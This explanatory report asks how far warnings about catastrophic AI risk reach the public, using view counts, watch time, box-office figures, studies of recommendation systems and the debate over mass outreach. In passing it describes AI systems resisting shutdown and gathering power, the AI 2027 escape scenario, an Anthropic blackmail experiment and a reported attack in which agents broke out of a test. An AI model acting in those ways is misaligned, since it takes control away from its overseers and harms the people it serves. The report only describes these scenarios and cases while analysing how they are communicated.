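# Can Warnings About Catastrophic AI Risk Reach a Mass Audience?

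## What counts as a mass audience, and how the question arose

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale. People who worry about it describe two main routes. One is loss of control, in which developers build a system that plans and acts better than humans do, its goal differs from the one they intended, and nobody can correct it or switch it off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a capable enough system might gather power and resist shutdown without malice, in pursuit of a goal that sounded harmless. The other route is misuse, in which people use a powerful system to cause mass harm, for example by having it help them design a pathogen. Until about 2023, the people who discussed these possibilities were mostly researchers, philosophers and the donors who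 funded them. Some of them have since tried to warn everybody else through AI-risk content, meaning videos, films, books, podcasts, posts and articles for non-specialists whose main subject is catastrophic AI risk.

Catastrophic AI risk is hard to popularise, partly because there is so little to show. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the problem since about 2003, holds that the capabilities it fears most cannot be demonstrated until it is too late. The vocabulary is also unfamiliar. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, warned a room of content creators that "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems) means nothing to ordinary listeners, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Noah Wilson wrote in *Effective AI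 Outreach* that the friends and family he tried to persuade thought the idea was far-fetched science fiction. They told him that earlier panics about technology had come to nothing, and that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. Communicators also cannot appeal to a settled expert view. Hundreds of AI scientists have signed a statement that treats extinction as a serious risk, but most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

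When warnings fail to reach a mass audience, some communicators blame the speakers more than the subject. Akshyae Singh, co-founder of the creator accelerator The Frame, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that his parents follow the argument when he explains it. MIRI likewise found the public and policymakers more receptive in 2023 than it had expected.

### Views, watch time and opinion

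Most claims about audience size are based on views. A view is one play that a platform counts under its own rules, so one person who plays a video three times can add three views. Reach is the number of different people exposed to a piece of content. Outsiders can usually only estimate it from views. Watch time is the total time viewers spend on a video, in hours or viewer-minutes. Average view duration is how much of a video people watch on average, in minutes or as a percentage.

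Surveys can measure both concern and salience. Concern is whether people say a risk worries them or seems likely. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things they care about or vote on. Concern can be high while salience is low. For example, someone may agree that AI could destroy humanity and still vote based on the cost of living.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to fold several of these quantities into one, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. A response post, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, sets out the formula:

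quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is a weight for the quality of the audience, Qf for how faithfully the video conveys its message, and Qm for how closely that message matches the one the evaluators want spread. View counts and video lengths come from YouTube's data, but the three weights are judgements, and none of the terms measures whether a viewer changed their mind. Because the terms are multiplied, halving any weight halves the result, and two evaluators who disagree about an audience can rank the same channels differently.

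A video's view count can be far higher than the number of people it persuades. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 20-minute video has a million views from 800,000 people, some of whom played it more than once. If half of them leave in the first minute, 400,000 hear the argument. If a quarter of those were already worried about AI, 300,000 remain to be persuaded. If one in ten of them is convinced, the video has persuaded 30,000 people, or 3 per cent of its view count. Different guesses would give a different number, but any plausible set would leave it far below a million.

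The same invented video has 100,000 hours of watch time, but the value of those hours is uncertain. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that also makes videos about AI, estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Its viewers were much less likely than its readers to belong to its target audience and were probably less engaged, although more of them would never have found the material otherwise. By that estimate, the invented video's watch time is worth between about 330 and 33,000 hours of reading.

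### Three tests of "mass"

One test of whether an audience counts as "mass" is the share of a population that the content reaches. The United States has more than 260 million adults, so a video that reaches a million of them, which would be a great success for most channels, has reached fewer than one in 250.

Another test is whether the people reached were already looking for the subject. A channel about AI risk can grow for years by finding more people who like hearing about it. Some advocacy groups therefore pay for sponsored collaborations, in which established creators make videos for their own audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew about 8,000 views on its own channel across 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million on a single paid collaboration. Viewers of a science channel, though, are still more curious about technology than most people. Janet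 Oganah, who posts on TikTok mainly about AI and work, is a clearer example. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, many of them in the African diaspora and East Africa, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from people who worry about AI catastrophe.

The last test of a mass audience is whether it comes back when no new model or scandal is in the news. A single hit or a week of headlines can draw a crowd that is gone a month later. In March 2023 an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, according to MIRI. Wilson complained that over the next couple of years extinction risk mostly fell out of major media conversation. He pointed to the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, which the press covered as a corporate drama.

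A video must go through several stages before it has any effect on the world, and people drop out at each one. Even content that passes all three tests has completed only some of these stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Someone produces AI-risk content | Number of works, cost |
| Distributed | A platform, publisher or creator puts it in front of people | Views, reach |
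| Watched | People stay long enough to follow it | Watch time, average view duration |
| Believed | They come to think the risk is real | Concern |
| Ranked as important | They put it ahead of other things they care about | Salience |
| Acted on | They write to a legislator, vote, donate or change jobs | Letters, votes, donations |

As many people can drop out late in this sequence as early in it. Surveys have repeatedly found that many people call extinction from AI plausible but few rank it high, even among their worries about AI. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described a similar sequence to find where it was losing people. A newcomer hears about the risk on a talk show or social media, looks it up, finds a website or book, grows concerned, and then subscribes to something that keeps the subject in view. MIRI concluded that nearly every step needed work and that it should start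 with the durable material, since a talk-show appearance achieves little if curious listeners then find nothing good to read.

### From elite institutions to YouTube

For most of its history, the AI safety field had little interest in reaching a mass audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and the money brought talented people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aimed its outreach at people who might do technical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller, was an exception.

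A few people explained AI risk to outsiders anyway. Robert Miles started a YouTube channel about it in 2017, and Kelsey Piper began writing for Vox in 2018. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong about why nobody had a plan for the public, mentions both. One participant recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in public conversation and sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. Another defended the neglect, arguing that the field had been tiny, that any list of policy demands would have become outdated every couple of years, and that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care, with no sign that this would change. A third rejected the premise, citing sympathetic newspaper coverage and British government funding for safety research as evidence that the groundwork had worked.

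The public could also do little to help if safety depended on a technical breakthrough. That changed as more people in the field began to think about slowing AI down, because voters can press governments to slow an industry. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that preventing dangerous machines from being built was an obvious option that deserved at least consideration.

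Two open letters followed in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Also in 2023, MIRI, which had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, began to move into communications and governance. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), researchers interviewed experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. According to Transformer's summary, when asked about the AI safety community's biggest mistakes, the experts most often named overly theoretical argument and insularity.

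Efforts to use entertainment and social media came later. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and toured to promote it. The Future of Life Institute opened a digital media accelerator that has funded 30 projects. The Frame ran an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output in that time to AI's effects on society. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow*, and a documentary, *The AI Doc*, presented the argument on film.

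### The argument over going wide

The older case for a small audience was that messages lose content as they spread. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Kerry Vaughan (2017) ranked ways of spreading ideas by how much of the message survives, from the game of telephone, which garbles a whispered sentence, to an email, which arrives as an exact copy. Vaughan was writing about effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. He thought its many interlocking ideas needed channels that preserve nuance, and others took this as a reason to avoid social media. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* accepted the model but rejected that inference, though it shared some of the doubts about mass media.

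A half-understood warning may backfire. Holden Karnofsky (2023), who wanted the right messages to spread, described how this could happen in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. A speaker tries to convince a friend that AI will be enormously powerful and that building it hastily is dangerous. The friend absorbs only the point about power, which is easier to grasp, and hurries off to help his own side build it first. Transformer cites a possible real case, since Bostrom's bestseller partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder* set out another early fear, that people who understood the warning perfectly well might panic, crash the stock market or stop obeying laws, but no comparable evidence supports it.

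Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, disagreed with MIRI's change of course in a footnote to its announcement. She wrote that the missing piece was stronger technical argument aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected more from a research consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest recent case against a popular campaign. Leicht objects more to organised movements than to explaining the risks, though he counts the Yudkowsky and Soares book among the signs of such a movement. He argues that a movement needs a stable demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing, so a campaign built on pausing at the level of GPT-4 would be unworkable now. A movement also needs visible victories, and nobody can see a fall in extinction risk.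 He also worries that organising a movement could discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht attributes to their belief that the opposition was authentic. He thinks the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if funders had been paying to organise it. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as young people or artists.

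Supporters of mass outreach argue mainly from how politicians behave. MIRI reasons that elected officials want to please constituents, so public demand makes regulation more likely even where MIRI's own proposals are unpopular. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get information from creators. Wilson points to nuclear disarmament and climate campaigns as cases in which public feeling forced governments to act. These are successes picked after the fact, so they are weak evidence of how often such campaigns work. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues, without relying on precedent, that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that the constituencies that take part will shape the result.

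Advocates have a partial reply on fidelity. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, says that audiences who hear "Pause AI" take away the broader message that AI is dangerous and that a feasible remedy exists. The objection in the same dialogue was that some would hear a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that save lives.

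Leicht and McCoy reach different conclusions, but both expect that the threat of extinction alone will not bring large crowds out to protest, and that a large movement would draw on anger over jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Leicht predicts that those causes would push catastrophic risk out of the resulting laws, while McCoy thinks laws will never address it without support from people who care about those causes. Their disagreement also matters for measuring a mass audience, because a video about lost jobs may bring criticism of AI companies to a huge number of people who learn nothing from it about catastrophic risk.

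## How many people AI-risk content has reached

The most popular videos about catastrophic AI risk have drawn up to about ten million views each, which would count as a hit on almost any YouTube channel. Among all the videos about AI that people watch on YouTube and TikTok, though, the subject takes perhaps one view in fifty. These are the largest works with a dated count:

| Work | Medium | Audience | Date of count |
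|---|---|---|---|
| Species, video on an Anthropic blackmail experiment | YouTube | 10 million views | April 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours, film on the *AI 2027* scenario | YouTube | 8.9 million views, 1.4 million watch hours | December 2025 |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | YouTube | 5.8 million views | April 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours, MechaHitler film | YouTube | 2.7 million views, 419,000 watch hours | December 2025 |
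| *SciShow* episode sponsored by ControlAI | YouTube | 1.8 million views | April 2026 |
| Another paid collaboration by ControlAI | YouTube | 1.6 million views | April 2026 |
| *The AI Doc* | US cinemas | $1.27 million, roughly 100,000 tickets | April 2026 |

80,000 Hours supplied the figures for its two films. It dated the figures December 2024, but it didn't start making these films until 2025, so the year is evidently a mistake. The other YouTube figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer. The largest is the least reliable because it relies on the word of Drew Spartz, who runs the Species channel.

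The list is incomplete. Rational Animations, which makes animated films about AI risk, and Kurzgesagt, a much bigger animation channel that covers science in general, have both published videos on the subject that might rank near the top. A video of Jeffrey Ladish with Senator Bernie Sanders about superhuman AI, which The Philadelphia Inquirer called viral, might also rank there.

### Views and complete viewings

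The two 80,000 Hours films are the best documented, because the organisation released their watch time as well as their views. One retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems automate AI research and escape human control. The other is about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself MechaHitler in 2025. The first film got at least 178 times the 15,000 to 50,000 views the team had expected.

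Dividing watch time by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for each film, which is 29 per cent of the *AI 2027* film and 35 per cent of the MechaHitler one. The *AI 2027* film's 8.9 million views therefore equal the watch time of about 2.6 million people watching from start to finish, and the MechaHitler film's 2.7 million views equal that of about 900,000. More people than that watched at least part of each film, and fewer watched all of it.

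Netflix and YouTube count views differently. Netflix divides the total hours watched by a title's running time. By that method, the *AI 2027* film had about 2.6 million views by December 2025, compared with 8.9 million by YouTube's count.

The trailer's 5.8 million views should be discounted more heavily. A trailer lasts a couple of minutes and is made to sell a film, so it can convey little of an argument. Studios also commonly run trailers as paid ads, and YouTube can count some of those plays as views.

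### *The AI Doc*, from cinemas to Netflix

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the most prominent attempt so far to bring AI risk to cinemas. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, is about to become a father and asks what kind of world his child will inherit. He interviews people who fear extinction, people who expect abundance, critics of both, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features opened it in 786 American cinemas on 27 March.

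Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. The daily takings listed by The Numbers add up to $646,020 for the opening weekend, which put the film twelfth in the country. Takings fell by 61 per cent the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. If a ticket cost $12 on average, the film sold about 106,000 tickets, or one for every 2,450 American adults. On 9 April, the last day on record, the average cinema took $26, or about two tickets. People had played the trailer about 55 times for every ticket sold.

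Documentaries about public issues rarely sell many tickets, which is a more likely explanation for *The AI Doc*'s low sales than bad reviews. Of the 57 reviews that Rotten Tomatoes collected, 86 per cent were positive. *October 8*, a 2025 film about antisemitism after the Hamas attack on Israel, took $1.37 million in American cinemas, according to The Numbers. It opened with barely a third of *The AI Doc*'s first-weekend takings but kept drawing audiences for longer. Universal released *The AI Doc* for home viewing only 18 days after it opened, so the distributor may never have planned a long run.

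Some issue documentaries earn much more. *Am I Racist?*, a 2024 comedy by the conservative commentator Matt Walsh, took $12.3 million, nearly ten times as much. Popular fiction can earn far more still. *Masters of the Universe* took $46.7 million in its first two weeks in American cinemas, and Fortune (2026) called its launch disappointing.

Most of the film's eventual audience will have seen it at home. It reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), and Netflix on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders appear in the film, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That is the number of people with access, and it would be similar for almost any title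 on Netflix, including those that hardly anybody plays. Even access was incomplete. One Australian reader replied that she could not find the film on Amazon Prime and that the YouTube link did not work in her country.

No figure for the film's audience on Netflix appears to be public, but other titles suggest an upper limit. *Monster: The Lizzie Borden Story Debuts at No. 1 on Netflix* (Seitz, 2026) reported that a new season of the crime drama *Monster* took the top spot with 12.1 million views in the week the film arrived. The headline of *NETFLIX Hits '26 Film Low Point* (McNulty, 2026) described the same week as the year's weakest for films on the service. *The AI Doc* very probably had fewer than 12 million views in its first week, and may have had far fewer. Even one million views that week would be about nine times as many as the film had in its whole run in American cinemas.

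### Books, broadcasts and other languages

Book audiences are harder to measure, because publishers seldom release sales figures and bestseller lists rank titles without reporting how many copies sold. Reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also takes far more time and effort than watching a video. If it takes six hours to read, about 233,000 people would have to finish it to match the 1.4 million hours viewers spent watching the *AI 2027* film.

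That comparison counts an hour of reading and an hour of watching as equal. If the film's hours are discounted the way 80,000 Hours discounts its own video hours, between 800 and 78,000 complete readings would match the film. A book with modest sales could therefore have done as much as the most successful film about AI risk, or much less, depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

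An established broadcast can reach a large audience faster than either. McNulty reported that the CBS news programme *60 Minutes* drew 6.8 million viewers on Sunday 20 September 2026, without a football game before it to raise the number. A guest who explained catastrophic risk on such a programme would reach more people in one evening than most YouTube channels do in a year. But the guest would have only a few minutes of the hour, and the producers would choose what to broadcast.

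All the works in the table are in English. *The AI Doc* had small cinema releases in New Zealand, Uruguay and Australia, and the news channel Antena 3 reported its arrival on Netflix in Romania. But a subtitled American film only reaches viewers who are willing to watch one, and it competes with work by local creators about local concerns.

### One view in fifty

Audience figures for individual works leave out everything else people watch about AI. The best available estimate of that larger total comes from *Memes > Doom*, a 2026 study in the newsletter Free Systems. Its researchers collected about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos posted in 2026, which together had more than two billion views. They transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software, then used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to judge each video's relevance, attitude to AI and topic. They set the thresholds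 for those judgements by checking samples by hand.

Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that opposed it by about three to one. The videos embracing AI seldom argued for the technology. Weighted by views, 43 per cent of them were AI-made memes and effects, such as dancing pandas, and another 25 per cent gave advice on using AI at work, to find a job or to manage money. Among the videos against AI, the largest topic was the theft of artists' work, at 22 per cent, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19 per cent, and job losses and general loathing of AI at 13 per cent each. Existential risk accounted for 8 per cent and the energy use of data centres for 6 per cent.

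The share of existential risk in the whole collection follows from two of these numbers. If a quarter of the videos oppose AI, and 8 per cent of that quarter concerns existential risk:

1/4 × 8% = 2%

Warnings about extinction received 2 per cent of two billion views, or about 40 million. By the same method, AI-made memes and effects received about 32 per cent, roughly sixteen times as many.

The 2 per cent figure is rough, mainly because it combines a three-to-one ratio that appears to count videos with an 8 per cent share that counts views. If the average video against AI had twice as many views as the average video embracing it, existential risk's share would rise to about 3 per cent, and if it had half as many, the share would fall to about 1 per cent.

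The choice of videos is another source of uncertainty. The researchers searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI, so they could have missed a calm explanation of how a system might escape control. They also excluded anything from before 2026, including the *AI 2027* film, even if many people were still watching it.

The language models may have misclassified some videos, and the category was loosely defined. Its examples include an interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a clip about an Anthropic model falling into the wrong hands, and a TikTok video that calls AI demonic. The TikTok video spreads fear of AI without explaining any risk, so the share of real AI-risk content may be below 2 per cent.

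One reader objected that AI-made memes are evidence of how people use AI, but not much evidence of what they think of it. Excluding the memes raises existential risk's share to about 3 per cent. Another reader pointed out that watching a clip doesn't mean endorsing it, and that a clip full of hostile comments counts the same as one people enjoy. That objection weakens any conclusion about whether the public likes AI, but it matters less for estimating how often people encounter the subject of extinction.

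The data are also from before the autumn of 2026, when AI risk was much more in the news, so the share may have risen since. Even if it tripled, existential risk would still have a much smaller share than memes.

### Beside ordinary entertainment

AI-risk content competes for attention with content on other subjects. On YouTube, the AI-risk channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, while the science channel Veritasium has more than 20 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

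Netflix figures allow a more precise comparison because each view is equivalent to one complete viewing. The Netflix figures in the next table come from What's on Netflix's *Most Watched New Netflix Movies of 2026 So Far* (2026), TheWrap's *'The Crash' Erupts on Netflix With 27.6 Million Views* and Channel Canada's *Netflix Top 10*. The figures for the two 80,000 Hours films are converted to the same measure.

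| Title | Complete viewings | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *War Machine*, feature film | 112 million | First 28 days | What's on Netflix |
| *The Crash*, documentary | 27.6 million | One week in May 2026 | TheWrap |
| *Freefall: A Reckoning for Boeing*, documentary | 4.7 million | One week in August 2026 | Channel Canada |
| *KPop Demon Hunters*, animated musical | 3.8 million | Its 49th week in the top ten | TheWrap |
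| *AI 2027* film | About 2.6 million | Release to December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| MechaHitler film | About 0.9 million | Release to December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |

*Freefall* is the fairest comparison for AI-risk content, because it too is a serious film about a technology that can kill people and the company responsible for it. It had nearly twice as many complete viewings in one week as the *AI 2027* film had in several months, though Netflix could promote it on its home page, while 80,000 Hours was starting a new channel. Even almost a year after *KPop Demon Hunters* first charted, people watched it more in a single week than they had watched the *AI 2027* film in total.

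These comparisons overstate how many more people entertainment reaches, because the same households watch a children's musical many times. A warning can also be useful with a smaller audience than a musical's. But the most successful films about extinction from AI would have been minor titles on Netflix, which matters to communicators who hope to make the subject a common topic of conversation.

### How far a few hits carry the total

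The six YouTube items in the first table have 30.8 million views in total, and the top two account for 61 per cent of them. The table overstates how well a typical video does because it lists popular videos and leaves out the hundreds that few people watched. Views are also concentrated within single organisations. The *AI 2027* film has 77 per cent of the combined views of the two 80,000 Hours films, and ControlAI's paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as the group's own channel.

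Averages mean little under these conditions. The two 80,000 Hours films average 5.8 million views, which is more than twice the second film's total and well below the first's. A funder who expected 5.8 million from a third film would be relying mostly on the first film's success. Makers also struggle to predict hits. The 80,000 Hours team greatly underestimated how many views its first film would get, and Spartz's ten-million-view video flopped until he changed its title.

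Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 80,000 Hours team took the second film's success as evidence that the first film's success was not just luck, and a new channel would be unlikely to get two films above a million views if hits came at random. But the two results were not independent, because the first film brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers, who gave the second an audience on the day it appeared. A new creator who copied the approach would not start with those subscribers.

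Concentration also makes the total audience smaller than the view count suggests. Someone who enjoyed the *AI 2027* film has probably seen other videos on the subject, because YouTube recommends more of what people already watch. The 30.8 million views could come from 20 million people or from 8 million, and no public data show which. The 2 per cent estimated from *Memes > Doom* also depends on hits, since a single video with ten million views would supply a quarter of the 40 million views it implies.

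### The three tests applied

No single work has come close to reaching a mass audience. If every view had come from a different American adult, the Species video would have reached 3.8 per cent of American adults and the *AI 2027* film 3.4 per cent. The real shares must be lower, since many viewers live abroad or watched more than once. On the same assumption, the six YouTube items together would have reached less than 12 per cent. The largest videos' reach is therefore comparable to that of a single edition of *60 Minutes*, which reaches about 2.6 per cent.

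The biggest works do better at reaching people who were not already looking for the subject. 80,000 Hours promoted the *AI 2027* film in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. Even if every recipient had watched it once, about 94 per cent of the views would have come from elsewhere. The share of people who clicked on the film when YouTube showed it to them also rose as the audience spread beyond newsletter readers. The Species video must also have reached well beyond the channel's subscribers, who would account for only about 3 per cent of its views if each had watched once. Many of these new viewers may already have liked videos about technology, however, and 80,000 Hours has said that it lacks good data on who watches.

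The *SciShow* episode passes this test more clearly, because its viewers came for general science. *The AI Doc* probably failed it in cinemas, where people had to pay for a film with AI in its title. It has a better chance on Netflix, where subscribers can try it at no extra cost after seeing it on the home page.

Whether an audience comes back when AI is out of the news is the hardest of the three to judge. The *AI 2027* film has the best evidence of a returning audience. It drew more views than the newer MechaHitler film on most days after that film came out, though by December 2025 daily views of both had fallen far below their peaks. *The AI Doc* left cinemas after two weeks. It reached Netflix in a month when AI companies' own leaders were calling for a slower pace, and Antena 3 built its report on the film around those events.

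On 12 October 2026, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a documentary about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pozirekides (2026), in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, described it as part of a series that Netflix makes quickly, while a story is still current. Its interviewees include Kokotajlo, whose scenario gave 80,000 Hours its biggest hit. The release suggests that a company with no stake in the AI safety movement expects the subject to attract viewers, at least while the attack is fresh. To pass the third test, either Netflix film would need to keep drawing viewers through months without a comparable incident.

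## Format, storytelling and production quality

Most viewers of the most popular AI-risk videos probably picked them from the thumbnails YouTube showed them, rather than searching for them. YouTube says that its recommendations account for more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. A video's format therefore affects how many people YouTube shows it to, as well as what they learn from it.

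### How a video finds viewers on YouTube

YouTube has billions of videos, too many to evaluate fully for each visitor, so a first set of models picks candidates and later models rank them. According to YouTube, recommendations on the home page depend mainly on what the viewer has watched before, while those in the "Up Next" list depend mainly on the video now playing.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer way of picking candidate videos, which YouTube already uses. It adapts Gemini, Google's language model. Each video gets a short code based on its text, images and sound, and videos that people often watch together get similar codes. The model takes the codes of roughly the last hundred videos a person watched and generates the codes of videos they are likely to click next, much as a chatbot generates the next word. It is trained on real clicks, sampled to favour those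 that went with engagement and satisfaction.

A system like this could help an obscure film about AI risk, because it can recommend the film to people who liked similar videos even before the film has an audience. In tests, the new model spread 95 per cent of its recommendations of long videos over 2.6 times as many titles as the older model did. But when YouTube added the new model's picks to its existing mix, views of long videos rose by only 0.8 per cent. Matching by similarity also tends to send a film about AI to people who already watch videos about technology.

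YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a thumbnail is on screen for more than a second, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a view. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2 and 10 per cent, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. If the *AI 2027* film's rate was in that range, YouTube showed its thumbnail between about 85 million and 430 million times.

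After the click, YouTube records how long people stay and surveys some of them about whether they liked the video. For short videos the share watched matters more, and for long ones the number of minutes does, YouTube says. A simple formula combines clicking and staying:

watch time per impression = click-through rate × average view duration

Suppose that 5 per cent of people shown a film click on it and watch nine minutes on average. The film then averages 0.45 minutes of watch time per impression. A more lurid title raises the click-through rate to 8 per cent, but many viewers feel misled and watch only five minutes on average, so watch time falls to 0.40 minutes per impression. The lurid title brings 60 per cent more views but less watch time. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a tool that shows different viewers up to three versions at once and keeps the one with the most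 watch time, so it would keep the original title. The full ranking system uses hundreds of signals, and YouTube does not publish their weights.

A film can do well by all these measures and still get few impressions, because YouTube ranks it against everything else a viewer might watch. In guidance from September 2026, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, YouTube named interest in the topic, competition and the time of year as limits outside a creator's control. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* says the system favours no particular format, but the site's layout can still favour one. In December 2025, according to PPC Land, YouTube cut the number of long videos in each row of the home page from six to two.

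Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video started playing only because a cursor rested on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). The older measure is now called "engaged views", and only that figure is comparable with the 2025 view counts for the 80,000 Hours films.

### How TikTok differs

A TikTok clip starts playing as soon as it appears on screen, so its first few seconds have to attract viewers the way a title and thumbnail do on YouTube.

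TikTok first shows a new clip to a small group of users, mixed in with more popular videos, and widens the audience each time the response is good, according to Tech Brew (2020). The company says that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier hits directly affect recommendations, The Independent reported. An unknown creator can therefore have a hit with an early clip, and a successful creator gets less of a head start than on a platform built around subscriptions.

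Users also choose less of what they see. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, point out that TikTok starts by inferring a new user's interests from behaviour such as watch time, without first asking whom the user wants to follow. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested which behaviour matters most. They ran pairs of automated accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each, with one account in each pair behaving differently. Watching a video for longer changed later recommendations more than liking it or following its creator. An audit more than three years earlier had found that following had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed between the audits, but it also seems to have ignored some of the automated accounts' likes and follows, so the newer ranking is uncertain.

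Feeds of short clips may be a poor place to build up an argument over several videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) simulated viewers who started with videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election on Shorts, YouTube's equivalent of TikTok. The recommendations moved sharply away from the subject after the first step and drifted towards cheerful, popular entertainment. Nobody has published the same test for AI risk. If the feed drifts away from it as it does from other grim and political subjects, a viewer who watches one warning to the end may get light entertainment next.

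### Why the 80,000 Hours films did well

The team behind the *AI 2027* film planned something like an explainer from the news site Vox. It turned out cinematic partly by accident, because its producer and editor, Phoebe Brooks, came from the film industry and its presenter, Aric Floyd, had been an actor. The film far exceeded its forecast, and the team credited its story form, cinematic shooting, strong opening and emotional ending, as well as Floyd's charm and knowledge. The team also kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the launch, which it called crucial.

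The second film, about the MechaHitler episode, had the same presenter and a similar style, which allows a rough comparison:

| Measure | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Average view duration, as reported | 29% | 35% |
| Watch time divided by views | 9.4 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
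| New subscribers per 1,000 views | 22 | 19 |

The figures for the second film are inconsistent. It runs for about 39 minutes, so if viewers watched 35 per cent of it on average, that would mean 13.5 minutes per view and about 610,000 hours in total. The team reported 419,000 hours. If the hours are right, the average viewer saw 24 per cent of the film, and its watch time equals about 650,000 complete viewings, well below the 900,000 that the 35 per cent figure implies. The percentage and the hours may cover different dates or count different plays. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it is impossible to tell which film held its audience better.

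The team suspected that the second film did less well because its story trails off in the second half. That explanation is plausible if viewers watched 24 per cent of the film, but it is a poor explanation for the lower view count if they watched 35 per cent, because they would then have stayed longer than they had for the first film.

The team also thought that people shared the first film more, in group chats and on social media. They did, but the extra sharing directly accounts for only about 5 per cent of the 6.2 million views that separate the films. Sharing brought in about 356,000 of the first film's 8.9 million views (4 per cent) and about 30,000 of the other's 2.7 million (1.1 per cent). Sharing could have had a larger indirect effect if the people who arrived that way watched for a long time and YouTube responded by recommending the film to others.

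The same reasoning applies to the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which supplied at most a small share of the views but may have given a new channel the early audience that YouTube needed to judge the film. The team took the rising click-through rate as a sign that the viewers YouTube found liked the film even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. That inference is shaky because a click in an email leads to a view without a YouTube impression, so most newsletter readers would not have counted towards the click-through rate. The rise still needs explaining, since the rate normally falls as YouTube shows a video more widely, but the new titles and thumbnails are at least as good an explanation.

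Neither production quality nor the presenter easily explains why one film had more than three times the views of the other. Both films looked expensive, Floyd presented both, and the second cost slightly more. Production quality and the presenter might explain why both films passed a million views, but the team would need to compare them with a plain film on a similar subject to show that.

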